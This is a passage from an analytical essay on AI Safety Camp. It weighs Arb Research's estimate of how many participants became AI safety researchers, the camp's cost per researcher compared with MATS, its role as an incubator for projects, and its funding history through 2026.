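Arb surveyed participants from every edition, and about a tenth of them, 24 people, replied. Because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, Arb's staff also looked up the careers of 101 participants in editions 4 to 6. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but published at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that followed from it. Some of the 21 were probably already moving into the field, so Holton removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That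 left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who plausibly changed career because of the camp.

The survey figure was higher, with four of the 24 respondents (16.7%) calling the camp pivotal. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp converted nobody among the people who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton thought 7.9% was the most reasonable of these numbers and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

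Leech, a director of the firm that did the study, was one of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. The study gives the number of these respondents as four in one place and five in another, so Leech's response makes up a quarter or a fifth of this evidence. The evidence on the eight people from the tracking data doesn't have this conflict of interest. They include Fabien Roger, who was at Redwood Research when the study came out, and Alex Mallen, who was at EleutherAI.

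Holton estimated the cost per new researcher by assuming 100 participants a year and using the lowest and highest yearly budgets the organisers proposed.

| Yearly budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The study's headline range of $12,000–30,000 uses the two middle results, which pair the cheaper camp with the low conversion rate and the more expensive camp with the high one. That would make sense if a bigger budget led to more conversions, but the data aren't enough to tell whether it does. The range is also a forecast of what a donor would get, because it combines planned budgets for future camps with a conversion rate from past ones.

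Holton compared the camp's cost per new researcher with Long-Term Future Fund grants of about $53,000 a year for someone building skills and $80,000 for a working researcher. Even if every skills grant produced a new researcher, the camp would cost about the same or less. But Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to weighing the cost of producing a researcher against the cost of employing one, since researchers have to be produced before a funder can employ them. A new researcher still needs a salary, and often more training.

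### Weaknesses of the estimate

Everyone who applies to the camp already cares about AI safety, and some would have become researchers without the camp. Holton acknowledged this and tried to account for it by judging each case, but he had no comparison group. Rejected applicants would be the obvious choice. If 5% of them also went from no publications to a career in AI safety, most of the camp's apparent effect would disappear.

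The numbers are also small. With 8 people out of 101, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 4% to 15%, which doesn't account for any mistakes Holton may have made in classifying the eight.

In a comment on Arb Research's study, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit said the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated as one thing. Holton replied that this was why he put more trust in the tracking data, which covered editions 4 to 6, all of them online and fairly consistent. Leech added that the result probably doesn't generalise. This matters for anyone deciding whether to fund the camp today, because all three editions took place before the organisers introduced project leads in 2023.

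Publications are an imperfect measure of who became a safety researcher. The 21 would include someone who published one machine learning paper unrelated to safety. They might not have included Marcel Mir if he had attended one of those editions. He joined edition 9 just after a law degree and worked on how companies could comply with a European rule on disclosing their training data. He later wrote on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that the camp was his way into AI governance and that he was about to start at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels.

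The study didn't assess the quality of anyone's research, which Holton considered too hard to judge. In the January 2024 debate about the camp's funding, a critic argued that this made the count misleading, because a few people produce most of the impact. The critic would rather have measured the total value of the research. The critic also noted that only two of the papers the organisers listed were from 2022 or later, and that neither was from a top conference.

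Linda Linsefors replied that the list covered only papers from camp projects, and that most of the camp's value lies in what participants learn and go on to do. She gave Marius Hobbhahn's later publications as an example. She agreed that a program with no very successful alumni would be in trouble, but she was less certain how well the camp's best alumni would have done without it. She had asked Arb to interview those alumni for a second report.

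If the critic is right about impact, the camp's effect on the one or two people who did the best work matters far more than whether it converted five people in a hundred or ten. Of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, Holton thought Lucius Bushnaq, a research scientist at Apollo Research, was the most impactful. Bushnaq wrote on the fundraising page that without the camp he would probably have started working in AI safety at least a year later, and plausibly not at all. Those outcomes are very different, and even he can't say which would have happened.

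### Conversion and acceleration

Kidd drew the same distinction when he responded to Arb Research. He wrote that much of MATS's impact comes from accelerating people who are already headed for AI safety research, making them better or faster at it. MATS recommends that applicants finish AI Safety Fundamentals first, so most of them already know about the field. He expected that without MATS they would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Linsefors accepted this account of MATS but said it was "very much not" what would happen to camp participants without the camp.

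Cost per new researcher can't be used to rank programs that do different things. Suppose MATS takes ten people who would all have become researchers anyway and gets each of them there two years sooner. The field gains twenty years of research but no new researchers, so by Holton's measure the money was wasted. A camp that brings in two new researchers who each work for ten years adds the same twenty years, but does well by that measure. It's also unclear how to divide the credit when someone attends both programs. Holton agreed with Kidd that the two programs can't be compared cleanly by cost per new researcher.

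The measure also undercounts the camp's effect because it leaves out people who started AI safety work sooner because of the camp. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support estimated that the camp brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months. Like Bushnaq, he was commenting in support of a fundraiser. The eight survey respondents who described a nudge are probably more typical.

Cost per participant is easier to compare. Holton's budgets work out to $600–3,000 per camp participant. Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program* gives $27,000 per scholar for MATS, which is 9 to 45 times as much. The gap may be wider now, since a MATS fellow's stipend alone is $19,200. MATS could still be the better use of money if each fellow gains that much more.

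The wiki also reports that MATS has trained 213 researchers, that 80% are in alignment work, and that they have produced more than 160 publications with over 8,000 citations. The 213 probably leaves out recent cohorts, as about 120 people received offers for summer 2026 alone. The 80% measures where alumni work, whether or not MATS influenced that, so it isn't comparable to the camp's 8%, which measures conversion. The closest figure for the camp is 71%, the share of Arb's survey respondents who worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. Of the 101 people Arb tracked, 48 had published something on AI.

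Kidd reported that by January 2024, 63% of past MATS scholars had applied for money to continue as independent researchers for at least four months, and 85% of those applicants had received it. So just over half of all scholars had persuaded a funder soon after finishing. This is slightly better evidence of quality, though funders may have relied partly on MATS's reputation.

### The price of a research year

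A unit that counts years of research could in principle cover both conversion and acceleration. A commenter on Arb Research's study pointed Holton to a model from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which uses the quality-adjusted research year. One such year is roughly a year of a research scientist's work, with other people's years scaled to match. Holton assumed each new researcher costs $30,000 and contributes ten of these years, so a million dollars would buy 33 researchers and 333 research years.

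Joel Becker replied that this was far too optimistic. In the model, a research engineer's year is worth a tenth of a scientist's, and each year of research is worth 20% less than the year before. At that discount, even an infinitely long career is worth only five years of present work. Ten consecutive years are worth about 4.5, so Holton multiplied 333 by 0.45. He then guessed that half of the camp's new researchers become scientists and ignored the rest, which halved the result to about 75. He added that newcomers take time to enter the field, and that a three-year delay would halve the estimate again.

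Holton had thought 333 looked similar to the model's estimate for one of the Center for AI Safety's own courses. At 75 or less, the camp does worse than that course.

The assumption of a ten-year career matters less than it seems, because the discount already shrinks the value of the later years. Cutting the career to its first five years removes only about a quarter of its value. The assumption matters much more if AI progress means that human researchers add little after some date. If that date were five years after the camp, someone who took three years to enter the field would have two useful years left, both heavily discounted, and the 75 would fall to about 15.

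Faster progress could also change which people are worth training. In a call for applications to a new residency, Anthropic (2026) argues that as models improve, the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most in research. It is therefore looking for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, and offers them the equivalent of $350,000–500,000 a year. The argument comes from a recruitment notice, so it naturally flatters the people Anthropic wants to attract. But if Anthropic is right, running experiments is becoming a less valuable skill, and the project lead, who has to choose a question and plan the work, gets more useful practice than a beginner who spends the camp learning to run them. Kidd had already criticised the Arb study for leaving out the value of training people to lead research.

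### A starting place for unusual projects

The organisers also present the camp as an incubator, where projects that would struggle to get a first grant can begin with volunteers. In their fundraiser for edition 11, they reported that alumni had founded 10 organisations and taken 43 jobs in AI safety, and that projects started at the camp had later received $1.4 million in grants.

The jobs alumni took are weak evidence of the camp's benefit, because many alumni would have found a job anyway, and the organisers' list includes positions at OpenAI, which the organisers consider harmful on balance. In Arb's survey, 14 of 20 respondents had mentioned their camp project in later applications, but only two thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job.

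The grants are more informative, because AI Safety Camp itemised them. They went to 11 projects, two of which received about two thirds of the money. A policy project from edition 8 received $594,000, and a project on whether it is impossible to keep artificial general intelligence safe received $305,000. Ellen reported the same amount for a project he leads, so more than a fifth of the total appears to have gone to an organiser's own work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports the camp, provided about half of all the grants. The other nine projects shared $479,000, which is still several times the cost of a lean edition.

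The policy project seems to be the one that became AI Standards Lab, which works on the technical standards behind the European Union's AI law. Ariel Gil, who works there, wrote that without the camp he would have found full-time work in the field at least a year later, and that the standards would be "a lot weaker". He is judging his own work, but others have backed it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $328,000 for AI Standards Lab and a partner, and $200,000 for the camp itself.

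An estimate that counts only new researchers would miss most of this. If the camp helped improve a European standard, that would be useful even if the people involved never published.

The incubator has also taken on projects to stop or pause AI development. It took on about five a year in 2024 and 2025, and Ellen expected ten for 2026. According to AI Safety Camp's list of outputs, team members in one edition 10 project handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and talked to thousands of people. Austin Chen, who gave $1,000 to the edition 11 fundraiser, said these projects were one reason he didn't give more. He disliked the polarisation they might cause, and thought it might even be good for advanced AI to arrive sooner.

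In a discussion of AI Safety Camp's funding case, one commenter relayed the objection that the camp's scope was "way too broad". They suggested letting donors fund only the kinds of project they liked, since many would support technical research but not advocacy, or the reverse. Ellen replied that the organisers spend more than half their time on communication and logistics for every team, and that earmarked donations could create conflict between parts of the camp.

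He and Robert Kralisch later tried it anyway, accepting earmarked gifts of at least $5,000 in AI Safety Camp's next donation drive. The camp's broad scope may put off some funders, but two donors gave $15,000 of the first $20,000 raised specifically for projects to stop or pause AI, the most controversial part of the camp.

### What funders did

For its first few years, the camp relied on irregular grants. By July 2022 these totaled $600,000, according to AI Safety Camp's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Future Fund gave $290,000, Effective Altruism Funds $180,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $130,000. The Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund later turned the camp down after Oliver Habryka advised against a grant.

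In January 2024 the organisers announced that they had no personal savings left and would not hold a tenth edition without funding. A budget version would cost $58,000, almost all of it for two organisers' salaries over four months, and they thought a minimal one might need only about $28,000. In the same appeal they cited Arb's figure of $12,000–30,000 per researcher. If large funders had believed that figure, the camp should have been an easy grant. Some may have doubted it, and others had less to give after FTX collapsed.

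Smaller donors kept the camp going. They gave $65,500 through the crowdfunding site Manifund, after the organisers asked for a two-week extension, and another $7,500 directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers added $30,000 in quick early grants, but the fund made no main grant that year. For edition 11, the organisers asked for up to $300,000 and raised $45,115, just above the $40,000 they needed to run 25 projects but far too little for stipends.

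The Survival and Flourishing Fund was more generous in 2025, recommending $200,000 for the camp, although $110,000 of that was a promise to match other people's donations. The whole recommendation came from one of the fund's three groups of evaluators, which had three members. The six evaluators in the main group recommended nothing for the camp and $289,000 for MATS. At least two of the three evaluators who supported the camp already thought well of it. Nell Watson had developed projects there over several editions, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had said he would start with the camp if he were to back a program of this kind. Their knowledge of the camp may have made them better judges of it, but the grant doesn't show that funders in general had changed their minds.

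Matching didn't bring in new donors quickly. In late January 2026, six weeks before the deadline, AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for edition 12 had raised nothing towards its $20,000 minimum, and $90,000 of the matching offer was unclaimed. Erik Leklem, then on an edition 11 team, later mentioned contributing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce the results of its 2026 round in the autumn and expected to distribute $20–40 million. Edition 12's basic costs of up to $126,000 would be less than 1% of that.
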